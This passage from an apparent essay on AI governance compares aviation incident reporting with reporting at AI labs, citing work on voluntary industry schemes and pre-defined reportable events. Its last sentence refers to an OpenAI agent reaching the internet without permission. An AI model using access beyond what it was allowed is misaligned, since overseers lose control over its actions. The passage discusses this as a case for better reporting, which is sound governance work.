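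Anonymity would also be harder to protect at AI labs, because perhaps a dozen people know about a given failure at a lab, while tens of thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake. Whoever collects the reports could wait and publish several similar incidents together, but other labs would then get the warning later.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary schemes can serve an important function in AI. In separate work, Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Labs could do this now, without a new law or a rival's cooperation. If OpenAI's list had included any agent reaching the internet without permission, staff would have had to report the problem in May, whether or not they thought it was serious.
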